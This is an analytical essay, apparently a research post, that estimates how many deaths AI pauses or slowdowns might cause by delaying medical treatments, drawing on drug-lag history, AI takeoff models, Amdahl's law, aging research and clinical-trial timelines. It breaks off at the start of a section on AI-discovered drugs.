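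Any estimate should also subtract the harm that waiting prevented. Wardell thought that practolol, a beta blocker already on sale in Britain, could save ten thousand American lives a year. Wright (1975), in *Untoward effects associated with practolol administration*, described 27 patients with damaged eyes, three of whom lost most of their sight. Gieringer's list of drug accidents includes about a thousand British claims over practolol, a hundred of them severe. Abraham and Davis (2006), in *Testing times*, call it the first British drug disaster after thalidomide. These injuries are far fewer than ten thousand deaths a year, so if Wardell's estimate was right, practolol would still have done more good than harm. Thalidomide could have harmed many more Americans. Gieringer estimated that FDA approval might have harmed another 10,000 to 19,000 people, although he thought the country avoided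 this largely by luck.

Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies*, applied the method to 27 uses of cancer drugs, counting years of life instead of deaths. They multiplied the typical gain in survival from each use by the number of people who die of that cancer in a year. Bortezomib, for example, adds 1.11 years for patients with myeloma, which kills 72,000 people a year, so a year's delay would lose 79,920 years of life. This was the median of the 27 results. The calculation assumes that every patient gets the drug, but in Ontario only 24% of people with advanced cases of the most common type of lung cancer get government-funded drug treatments. Stewart and colleagues replied that delay would still lose many years of life even if few patients got the drug. They also granted some validity to the criticism that many experimental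 drugs turn out not to work.

That criticism applies more strongly to AI. Stewart and colleagues chose drugs that had already succeeded, so they knew the size of the benefit and the date of approval. Nobody has yet designed the treatments that advanced AI is supposed to produce. Anyone who uses the same method for an AI pause has to guess when those treatments would arrive with and without the pause, and multiply the result by the probability that they would work.

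### Killing, letting die or neither

This comparison concerns causation, meaning whether certain people would have lived if a treatment had come sooner. It doesn't settle whether whoever caused the delay killed them, let them die, or did neither. Writers on the drug lag often overlooked this distinction. In 1981 the Wall Street Journal ran an editorial on beta blockers under the headline "100,000 Killed". A recent paper, *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, likewise calls it an empirical finding that regulatory delay "kills people". Its first evidence is a study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that the 1962 law made consumers worse off. Peltzman measured that loss in money, so his finding doesn't establish that regulatory delay killed anyone.

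Readers of Bostrom's 2026 paper argued over the same step in an online discussion. One wrote that a pause would probably cause grave harm to billions of living people by delaying medical progress. Another objected to the word "harm". He said that someone with cancer can sue a factory that released the carcinogen, but not a scientist who retired a year before they would have found the cure, or an agency that rejected the scientist's grant application. In his view, the patient may be angry with the scientist or the agency, but neither of them did the harm.

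The first reader replied that someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head and so prevents a life-saving operation harms the patient. He argued that a government that forbids companies to develop AI uses force in the same way, which makes it very different from a scientist who merely chooses to stop work. His opponent agreed that the gunman harms the patient but denied that force is the reason, since a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also harms the patient without anyone using force. The opponent also thought that forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but not everyone who might have benefited from discoveries the scientist never made.

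The two readers ended up closer than they had first seemed. The second reader conceded that anyone who dies suffers a harm, and said his question was who is responsible for it. He worried that calling a pause harmful puts an extra burden on its supporters, because people demand a stronger justification for harming someone than for failing to help. He accepted that regulation "carries a cost of human lives", and noted that Bostrom also writes of costs. The first reader cared more about the outcome, and thought that if he died because someone had blocked a cure, calling it a forgone benefit would not make it any better for him.

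The surgeon comparison is the strongest argument for treating a pause as something close to killing, since most people think stopping a rescuer is worse than failing to attempt a rescue. But the surgeon has a patient on the table and a known operation that affects no one else, while a pause would block treatments that don't exist yet for patients nobody can name. Supporters of a pause also want it because they think developing advanced AI endangers everyone. Someone who stops an ambulance from driving through a crowd has not murdered the patient inside, even if the patient dies. Whether a pause resembles the ambulance case depends on how dangerous AI is.

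Delays with the same death count can carry very different degrees of responsibility. Suppose a treatment arrives in 2041 instead of 2040. If a company caused the delay by choosing to postpone its own model, it is in much the same position as the scientist who retires. If a government caused the delay by imposing the postponement by law, it is closer to the person with the gun, unless the danger justifies the postponement.

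## How much an AI pause would delay treatments

An AI pause delays the arrival of AI systems that can do expert medical research, which in turn delays the treatments they help to produce.

Pass-through is the treatment delay divided by the length of the pause. It is the product of two ratios, one for each step:

pass-through = (AI delay / length of pause) × (treatment delay / AI delay)

Suppose a 12-month pause delays advanced AI by six months, which in turn delays treatments by three months. Each step halves the delay, so the pass-through from the pause to treatments is 0.25. The estimated number of deaths is therefore a quarter of what it would be if each day of the pause delayed treatments by a day.

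### Anthropic's six-week delay

A recent decision by Anthropic shows how large the difference can be. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out steps towards slowing down, including delaying pretraining of the company's next model. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when developers train it to predict huge amounts of text. The company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

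Amodei has personal reasons to care about medical progress. He began his career as a biologist, and he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He rejects a full pause, partly because of the benefits he expects from AI.

Counting all 42 days of the six-week delay at the 2024 rate of about 171,000 deaths a day gives 7.2 million deaths.

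Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a far shorter delay. A model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting nonprofit where he works, suggests that dangerous AI capabilities will arrive a median of only two to three days later. If treatments are delayed by the same amount, the estimate is 0.34 to 0.51 million deaths, or 5% to 7% of the day-for-day count. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, but even a 15-day delay would give 2.6 million deaths, about a third of the day-for-day count. All these figures assume that the treatments would prevent every death.

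A delay of two or three days usually wouldn't matter for a drug that takes years to develop, but occasionally it would matter a lot. Suppose a committee that approves trials meets every 30 days. A three-day slip has a one-in-ten chance of making a drug miss a meeting and wait another 30 days, so the average delay is still three days.

### How the model works

The AI Futures model simulates a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up research by writing code and helping to choose experiments, and the faster research produces better AI systems. ronbodkin, who built a variant of the model, describes two of its main assumptions in *AI Takeoff* (2026). The first is that computing power grows by about 180% a year, regardless of how research is going. The second is that AI "research taste", or skill at judging which experiments are worth running, improves by three standard deviations for each year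 of progress at the 2025 pace. The model's median date for AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all mental work is July 2027.

Delaying one pretraining run interrupts little of this. Researchers keep testing ideas with the models they already have, and new chips keep arriving. When the run starts in January, it can use methods developed during the six-week delay. The main loss is probably the help the new model would have given researchers if it had been ready sooner.

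The estimate covers only the pretraining delay, but Rojas reports that Anthropic has also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment and other projects, which could slow the company further. The model's assumption about research taste is also uncertain. ronbodkin thinks AI will be slow to learn to judge whether a promising result will matter in real use, because this is hard to measure. In his variant of the model, if that skill improves by only half a standard deviation a year, AI that outperforms experts arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027.

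The delay calculated for one company may also overstate the delay for the world, because patients benefit from whichever developer builds the necessary AI first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is substantial for Anthropic's competitive position, but if a rival is only a day behind, it can limit the world's loss to a day. If Anthropic is not in the lead, the world may lose nothing.

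The model also leaves out the time biologists need to turn AI capability into treatments, so it can help estimate only the first of the two ratios.

### Waiting before using each new model

Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a new frontier model to improve later models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own.

Lifland's group estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The second milestone matters more for medicine, which needs many kinds of expertise besides AI research. The estimate assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland considers generous. For a 14-day wait, the group estimates a delay of two weeks for the first milestone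 and four weeks for the second. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new AI model. It can be shorter than the sum of the waits, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and assumes six more generations of models once AI starts to improve itself. Six full waits would total 84 days, more than twice the 37 days in the delay model.

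Other rules limit computing power instead of time. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that capping the share of computing power used to improve AI capabilities at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

The table multiplies each delay by 171,000 deaths a day. The delay estimates refer to slightly different AI milestones. The death totals are based on the assumptions that a delay in AI delays treatments by the same amount and that those treatments would prevent every death.

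| Policy | Delay to advanced AI | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days | 0.34–0.51 million |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 4–5 weeks | 4.8–6.3 million |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 3.5–5 months | 18–26 million |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | about a year | 62 million |

If developers keep to it throughout, the 14-day wait leads to roughly ten or more times as many deaths as a six-week delay, even though it sounds milder. The announced length of a slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how many deaths it would cause.

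### A halt in one country or in all of them

If the United States stopped alone, China would eventually take the lead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the US lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up. Much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and a US halt would slow both.

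A five-year US halt would therefore delay the world's most capable AI by less than five years. If Chinese developers took one year to catch up and then advanced as fast as the Americans would have, the world would end up one year behind. If they advanced at half that speed, they would make two years' progress in the remaining four, leaving the world three years behind. The slower case is plausible because *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. These two cases would put the first ratio between 0.2 and 0.6.

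An international halt has no such leak if every country keeps to it, so the first ratio could be close to one. The AI Futures Project thinks an agreement could delay superintelligence by years and potentially decades. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, about 12 years later than the group's model suggests. If treatments due in 2035 also came 12 years late, nearly a billion people would die in the meantime, on the projections given earlier.

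But that is an upper limit. The proposal would slow AI research without stopping it, so AI would keep getting better at biology and some treatments would arrive before 2040. Others might come without advanced AI.

### What biologists can do during a pause

Whether a delay in AI delays treatments by the same amount depends partly on what medical researchers can do in the meantime. Anthropic's current models remain available while the next one is delayed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international halt to dangerous AI advances that would also keep current, safe applications in use.

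A pause could even give biologists more computing power. The simplest proposal from the AI Futures Project would require companies to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers. In a milder example from Larsen and Dean, customers' share of computing power rises from 19% to 51%, while the share for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. IFP, an American think tank, suggests moving computing power and talent into new applications if automated AI research becomes too dangerous. If biologists used a 12-month halt to do work that would otherwise have taken three months after advanced AI arrived, treatments would arrive nine months later and the second ratio would be 0.75.

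A hasty halt could instead push the second ratio above one. The AI Futures Project warns that countries without good ways of checking on each other might have to shut down most of their AI chips for a time. Biologists would then lose tools they already rely on.

Some people would exempt biomedical AI from a pause. A commenter on Piper's Planned Obsolescence essay objected that AI biologists seem extremely dangerous, since a system as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 was with language could threaten civilization. This is a serious problem for a broad exemption, because gene therapies often use modified viruses to carry genes into cells, and a model that designs better carriers may share some abilities with one that designs better pathogens. A model that detects tumours in scans is much less dangerous.

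A broad exemption would also be hard to police. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, because companies know more than regulators do and most projects mix the two. Medical research has the same problem, since a company could train a general model, test it on biology, and call the whole project medical.

Most medical uses wouldn't need an exemption, because these proposals restrict training and AI research, not the use of existing models. Smaller specialised models might also fall below the limits on training. An exemption matters mainly for large new biology models, which are also the hardest to judge safe. If those models could produce a third of the treatments on time, an exemption that worked would prevent about a third of the deaths from the delay. It wouldn't prevent delays to treatments that need general-purpose AI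 better than today's.

Governments may also exempt the wrong work. Bostrom worries that a national security exemption would move AI from civilian to military use, and that badly designed rules would slow useful applications without reducing the real dangers. Under such rules, treatments could arrive late even if advanced AI arrived on time, and multiplying the two ratios would count none of the harm.

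### Catching up, losing investment and never restarting

Developers can regain some of the lost time after a pause. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) opposes delaying training itself because this creates an "algorithmic overhang", a stock of better methods that developers haven't yet applied. Chips can pile up too. If a one-year halt leaves enough of both for AI to advance at twice its normal speed for the next six months, the final delay is six months.

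Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both point out that catching up quickly after a pause is also dangerous. The AI Futures Project's proposal for an international deal includes a threat of mutual destruction of computing power, partly because unused chips could allow a very rapid advance if the deal collapsed. Carrying out that threat would leave developers with less computing power for catching up, so treatments would come later.

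A pause could also drive investors away. According to ronbodkin, the AI Futures model's assumption of fixed growth in computing power is reasonable over about two years unless the market crashes. A long halt might cause a crash, and Bostrom lists recession among the possible results of a pause. If computing power were growing by 180% a year, cancelling one year's expansion would leave developers with just over a third of what they had planned. A recession could also reduce spending on medical research. Income from existing models would partly offset the lost investment, which is one advantage of letting companies keep serving customers.

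For a one-year halt that every leading developer observes and that ends on time, a pass-through of between 0.5 and 1 seems reasonable. The lower end requires developers to catch up quickly and biologists to make good use of the AI they have. The upper end is more likely if investment falls or if the treatments need AI much better than today's. This range is a judgement, since there has been no such pause from which to measure the effect on medicine.

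The possibility that a pause never ends could matter more than everything else in this calculation. Bostrom fears that a brief moratorium could harden into a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever making it officially permanent. Take a one-year pause with a 5% chance of lasting 50 years, and assume that treatments slip by as much as the pause lasts. The expected delay is

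0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.45 years

A 1% chance gives an expected delay of about 1.5 years. If people would find the same treatments after 20 years without advanced AI, a 5% chance gives an expected delay of just under two years.

There is no good evidence for either percentage. A ban by one country is unlikely to last for decades if rivals keep developing AI, and the AI Futures Project expects domestic rules to last a fairly limited time. An international agreement is more likely to last if it is stable, which also makes it effective. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually. A fixed end date, or clear conditions for restarting, would reduce the risk of a pause lasting for decades.

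### When an accident causes the halt

Not pausing can also lead to a long delay. A serious AI accident, even one far short of a global catastrophe, could turn governments against AI and lead to a longer and cruder halt than anyone would have planned. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI eventually, perhaps because harmful incidents keep happening. He warns that if nobody has worked out how to do it by then, policymakers will adopt a flawed method.

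An emergency halt is more likely to remove models that people already use. Parekh (2026) writes in *'All Together Now' in AI* that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. That was less than half as long as Anthropic's pretraining delay, but it would have immediately affected biologists who used those models.

Suppose an accident would delay treatments by ten years. A planned one-year pause with a pass-through of 0.75 would delay them by nine months. The pause therefore shortens the expected wait if it lowers the chance of such an accident by more than 7.5 percentage points. For a delay that sets treatments back three days, as Anthropic's might, the threshold is less than 0.1 percentage points. Even a small improvement in security or alignment could therefore bring treatments forward on average.

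A planned pause could make an accident more likely if developers spend it building up chips and methods and then rush to use them. Bostrom adds that a pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to accept another when it would help. Those who warned of danger could also lose credibility if governments ignore them and no disaster follows.

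## How far AI could speed up research on aging

No existing treatment stops people from aging, so the number of deaths caused by delaying advanced AI depends on how much AI could speed up the search for one. Estimates range from less than three to more than thirty times as fast. At ten times, a decade of research would take one year.

### The case for a large speed-up

Piper argued in Planned Obsolescence that each field has too few people, leaving dozens of useful problems that nobody is working on. AI could fill these gaps, in her view, because one trained model can do many tasks at once. She cited an estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model, would be enough for it to do tens of millions of tasks in parallel, and she expected a superhuman model to do even more. She concluded that AI could increase the number of top biomedical researchers from tens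 of thousands to the equivalent of hundreds of millions.

That would be over a thousand times as much effort, but research wouldn't become a thousand times faster if most of the new researchers had to wait for the same experiments. In the example from the discussion of her essay, AGI arrives in 2035 and a cancer cure in 2040 instead of 2200. This fits 165 years of work into five, a 33-fold speed-up.

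Amodei makes a more detailed case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into the five to ten years after "powerful AI" first exists, a tenfold speed-up. By "powerful AI" he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

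Amodei thinks roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as gene sequencing or better microscopes. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. He argues that a large supply of brilliant researchers would make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

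The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because we already know which idea worked. In the 1980s nobody could tell which of the many odd features of bacteria would prove useful, and testing them all would have taken a lot of lab work.

Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, although both would mean about a hundredfold speed-up. He treats them differently because he thinks each round of experiments has a minimum duration, while scientists may be able to run very many experiments at once.

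His list of likely results includes doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. He argues that this would continue a trend, since life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. But he acknowledges that most of that rise came from preventing early deaths, especially among children. Slowing aging is a different problem, so the trend is poor evidence that biologists would double lifespans this century without AI. If they wouldn't, then compressing the century's progress into a decade wouldn't double lifespans either.

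### The effect of speeding up only part of the work

Suppose AI speeds up the thinking in a research project but not the experiments. If thinking takes a share p of the total time, and AI makes it k times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. Its denominator is the project's new duration as a share of the old one. The experiments still take 1 − p, and the thinking shrinks from p to p/k.

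A ten-year project might consist of six years of thinking and analysis and four years of experiments. If AI makes the thinking and analysis a thousand times faster, those six years shrink to about two days. The experiments still take four years, so the project is only about 2.5 times faster. Making the thinking and analysis a million times faster instead would save only about two more days.

| Share of time AI can speed up (p) | Overall speed-up if that part is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if that part is 1,000 times faster |
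|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |

To get Amodei's tenfold speed-up this way, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the time that research takes.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which analyzes 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI model, offers some evidence on p. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the analysis puts physical work at about 40% of researchers' time in laboratory sciences such as biology and chemistry. That would make p about 60%. Anthropic's economic model estimates that if AI did all the non-physical work, output would be three to four times as high in these sciences and 15 to 16 times as high in some computational fields. With current AI, the model estimates that output is 1.41 times as high in chemistry and about twice as high in computing and statistics.

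A factor of three to four is more than the formula's limit of 2.5, but Anthropic's model measures how much research a fixed budget buys, while the formula measures how long one project takes. If physical work took 40% of the time but only 30% of the money, making everything else free would let the same budget pay for 3.3 times as much research.

These numbers are rough. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (9bow, 2026), a Korean summary of the analysis, the time shares come from SciNet, a dataset of research tasks built with a language model. Anthropic presents the results as scenarios, not forecasts.

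For aging research, 60% is probably too high, because it is a share of working hours and much of an aging study is waiting. A biologist may need only a few hours a week to look after a group of mice, but a study of how long they live still lasts until they die.

### Slow experiments and missing data

Laboratory mice usually live for two to three years, so testing whether a treatment extends their lives takes about three years if the mice are young at the start. Three studies that each depend on the results of the last would take about nine years, nearly all of Amodei's decade. Starting with old mice saves time but can miss treatments that only work early in life. A treatment that clearly works in mice may also not work in people, so it still needs human trials.

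Work on cells is faster, though still slow compared with software. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, gives typical times. The routine task of copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day, and the bacterium *E. coli* divides every 20 minutes.

McCarty also doubts that there is enough good data for even a very intelligent AI to learn from. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe in the world, yet hundreds of its roughly 4,400 genes have unknown functions. Biologists often can't predict whether a plant gene put into *E. coli* will produce a working protein. Most of their methods measure a cell at a single moment, which makes it hard to learn how one change leads to another.

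Living things also have backup systems that make causes harder to identify. When scientists removed a gene called Akt1 from mice, about 40% died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal. An AI with complete information about the gene's protein might still not have predicted that split. Aging is probably at least as hard to predict, because it involves many such systems over decades.

Some obstacles are more mundane. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project was failing because a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. Rodriques concluded that a robot would need to be able to notice an oily film on a dish before it could replace the lab's human staff.

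### Using fewer experiments

The formula assumes that AI leaves the experiments as they are. Amodei rejects that assumption. He expects AI to design and direct experiments and to invent new methods, and he says the most common misconception about his argument is that AI would only analyse data. He adds that AI could learn more from a first round of experiments and so make the second round more precise.

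We can add this to the formula. If better ideas cut the time spent on experiments by a factor of m, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p)/m + p/k)

With p at 60% and k at 1,000, halving the time spent on experiments raises the overall speed-up from 2.5 to 5. Cutting it to a quarter raises the speed-up to almost 10. For Amodei's forecast to hold, AI would therefore have to cut the time experiments now take by about three quarters, which is still a lot, but much easier to believe than eliminating experiments entirely.

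Researchers could save time by skipping experiments that would fail and by using faster methods. McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli* with *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium that doubles in under ten minutes. He also hopes for a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace many lab tests, though building one would first take a lot of lab work. Running more experiments at once would also help, if there were funding for them.

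The number of steps that have to happen in order limits how much AI could speed up research on aging. In the discussion thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter considered AI systems that learn far more than people do from each observation but still have to wait for one result before planning the next test. A fourfold saving seems plausible for work on cells, where there are many failed experiments to avoid. It seems less plausible for lifespan studies, which are slow even when they succeed.

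A reliable biomarker, meaning a measurement that shows within months whether aging has slowed, would change that. Amodei guesses that this is the most important thing missing. Researchers already sell and use "aging clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA. But they don't know whether a drug that lowers the clock's reading also makes people live longer, and the direct way to find out is to wait and see how long people who take it live.

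### Aging research in 2026

The longest-lived laboratory mouse on record died in 2003, about a week before its fifth birthday. It came from Andrzej Bartke's laboratory at Southern Illinois University and had no working growth hormone receptor because of a genetic change made before birth. No drug has since come close to producing that lifespan in mice.

| Method | Approximate gain in typical mouse lifespan | When it starts |
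|---|---|---|
| Mutations that block growth hormone | 50% in some strains | Before birth |
| Eating 40% less | 35% | Early adulthood |
| Rapamycin plus trametinib | 30% | Adulthood |
| Rapamycin alone | 10–25% | Adulthood or old age |
| Blocking the protein IL-11 | 25% | Middle age |
| Partial reprogramming | 7% | Old age |

Rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients, has the best evidence for extending life in mice. In 2009 the Interventions Testing Program, in which three American laboratories run the same mouse experiment, found that it worked even when treatment began at 20 months, roughly age 60 in human terms. In 2025 a team at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing in Cologne got a larger effect by adding trametinib, a cancer drug. Amodei wrote that some drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, but the upper end of that range is well above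 what these drugs have done in mice.

Partial reprogramming attracts the most hope because it aims to make old cells young again instead of slowing their decline. In 2006, Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory found four genes that together turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. Briefly switching on some of these genes may restore an old cell's function without erasing its identity, but leaving them on too long can lead to tumours.

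The lifespan result comes from a small study in which researchers at Rejuvenate Bio gave three of the genes to mice aged 124 weeks. The treated mice lived a median of 18.5 more weeks, compared with about 9 for untreated mice. This doubled the life they had left but added only about 7% to their total lifespan.

In January 2026 American regulators cleared Life Biosciences, a Boston company, to run the first human trial of partial reprogramming. Its treatment uses a virus to carry three of the reprogramming genes into the eyes of people with glaucoma or another disease of the optic nerve. The trial mainly tests safety. Success would be an important step, but it would not show whether the method can rejuvenate a whole body.

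Nobody has yet shown that any drug makes people live longer by slowing aging, and several promising results in animals have not carried over to people. Clearing "senescent" cells, which have stopped dividing and cause inflammation, lengthened the lives of mice by about a quarter. But in 2020, Unity Biotechnology's first drug for clearing these cells did no better than a placebo against arthritis of the knee. A drug that acts on the same pathway as rapamycin failed in 2019 to protect older people from respiratory illness. In a later trial, healthy volunteers who took low doses of rapamycin itself for 48 weeks had no significant change in abdominal fat, the main outcome.

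Gains in lifespan also tend to be smaller in longer-lived species. Single mutations can make a nematode worm live several times as long, but the best ones in mice lengthen life by about half. Some people in Ecuador have a faulty growth hormone receptor, as Bartke's mouse did. They rarely get cancer or diabetes, but they don't live unusually long. Only one of two long studies of monkeys on restricted diets found that they lived longer. If this pattern holds, a treatment that adds 30% to a mouse's life may add only a few years to a person's.

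AI has begun to contribute to this work. In 2025 OpenAI and the longevity company Retro Biosciences used a specialised model to redesign two of Yamanaka's proteins. In laboratory dishes, the new versions raised markers of reprogramming more than fiftyfold. This is a large improvement in one step of developing a treatment, but it doesn't mean a treatment will arrive fifty times sooner.

### What AI has changed in laboratories so far

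In mathematics, AI has already proved results that people had tried to prove for years. A computer can check a proof against formal rules, so an AI system can make many attempts and quickly learn which ones work. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) points out that in biology, someone has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can reason well enough to help biologists, but much weaker evidence that biology will speed up as much as mathematics.

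*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), the best survey so far, supports this. It surveyed 637 scientists and found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. For a scientist who works 45 hours a week, doing the same work in 38 is a speed-up of about 1.2 times. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking the AI's output.

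About 41% of the scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. The partial speed-up formula predicts this pattern when AI speeds up generating ideas but testing stays slow. A longer backlog could still be useful if scientists can now choose better ideas to test, but the survey doesn't show whether they can. Its participants also came from online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users.

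Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two recent AI systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and a similar system called Robin, that did weeks or months of reading and analysis in hours. Robin proposed a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness. Turning a candidate into a treatment takes far longer. For example, rentosertib, an AI-discovered drug for lung scarring, is still in trials.

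Automated laboratories could relieve the bottleneck, but they can be prohibitively expensive, and the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that they can handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the clearest breakthroughs have come in fields that already had good data, such as the study of protein structures. Aging research has no comparable data on which treatments lengthen human life.

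### Forecasts and what they imply

In his 2024 essay, Amodei gives 7 to 12 years as an aggressive timeline for his whole list, including the doubled lifespan, or between 2031 and 2036. He notes that people might not know by then whether they had doubled the lifespan, since nobody would have had time to reach 150. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said AI might help cure all disease within the next decade or so. Both men run companies that sell AI, though both have also done research in neuroscience.

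Working scientists expect AI to become much more capable, but surveys of their views have covered research in general, not aging specifically. Radar Digital reports that in Anthropic's survey of 528 researchers, mostly from the life and health sciences, about 40% thought AI would be able to do entire research projects independently by 2030. About 64% thought it would be able to by 2035, and 16% said it never would. These researchers already knew AI well, so they may be more optimistic than their colleagues.

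OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. OpenAI asked 250 people to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). The 98% would include anyone who expected the discovery after nine years instead of ten, so it doesn't show how large a speedup respondents expected.

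When a cure arrives depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose advanced AI arrives in 2035 and biologists would otherwise cure aging in 2100 or 2200. The cure would then take 65 or 165 years divided by the speed-up.

| Speed-up | Cure arrives if otherwise due in 2100 | Cure arrives if otherwise due in 2200 | Effect of AI arriving a year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2061 | 2101 | 7 months' delay |
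| 10 | 2041 | 2051 | 11 months' delay |
| 33 | 2037 | 2040 | Nearly 12 months' delay |

The last column accounts for the work biologists still do during the extra year. They complete a year's research at the old speed. With AI, the same research would have taken 1/S years, where S is the speed-up, so the cure is late by 1 − 1/S years.

A pause would lead to a similar number of deaths in the slow and fast cases. If a cure is due in 2041, about 73 million baseline deaths would occur during a delay of 0.9 years. If it is due in 2061, about 60 million would occur during a delay of 0.6 years. The totals are close despite the shorter delay because more people will be dying each year by 2061. The two cases differ mainly in who would die. Someone who is 60 in 2026 would be 75 in 2041 and might well live to benefit from the cure. By 2061 that person would be 95, and most people of that age would already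 have died with or without a pause.

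## How long clinical testing and approval would take

A treatment that reverses aging in mice would usually need years of human trials before doctors could prescribe it and it could save lives. Clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). Trials add to the research time with or without an AI pause, so slow trials affect when a treatment arrives and who is still alive to receive it, but they don't by themselves reduce the number of deaths due to a delay.

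### What each phase tests

Drug developers usually test a new drug in three phases before asking for approval. The descriptions of the phases below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research. The success rates come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* and cover 2014 to 2023.

| Phase | Participants | Length | What it tests | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
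| 1 | 20–100 healthy people or patients | Several months | Safe doses and immediate side effects | 47% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Early signs of benefit, more side effects | 28% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | Whether the drug works, rarer or slower side effects | 55% |
| Regulatory review | None | Varies | Whether the evidence justifies approval | 92% |

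Multiplying the four rates gives 6.7%, so about one in 15 drugs that enter Phase 1 reaches patients. The FDA's rates for individual phases are different (70%, 33% and 25–30%), but multiplying them also gives about 6%.

The longest trials in the table add up to about six and a half years, well short of the ten-year total. Recruiting participants and waiting between trials take up much of the rest. Recruitment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). The gaps between trials grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). AI could shorten both without any advance in biology, for instance by finding eligible patients in medical records or preparing the next trial before the current one ends. So far the total has not fallen much.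 It was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024 before returning to 10.

### How AI-discovered drugs have done

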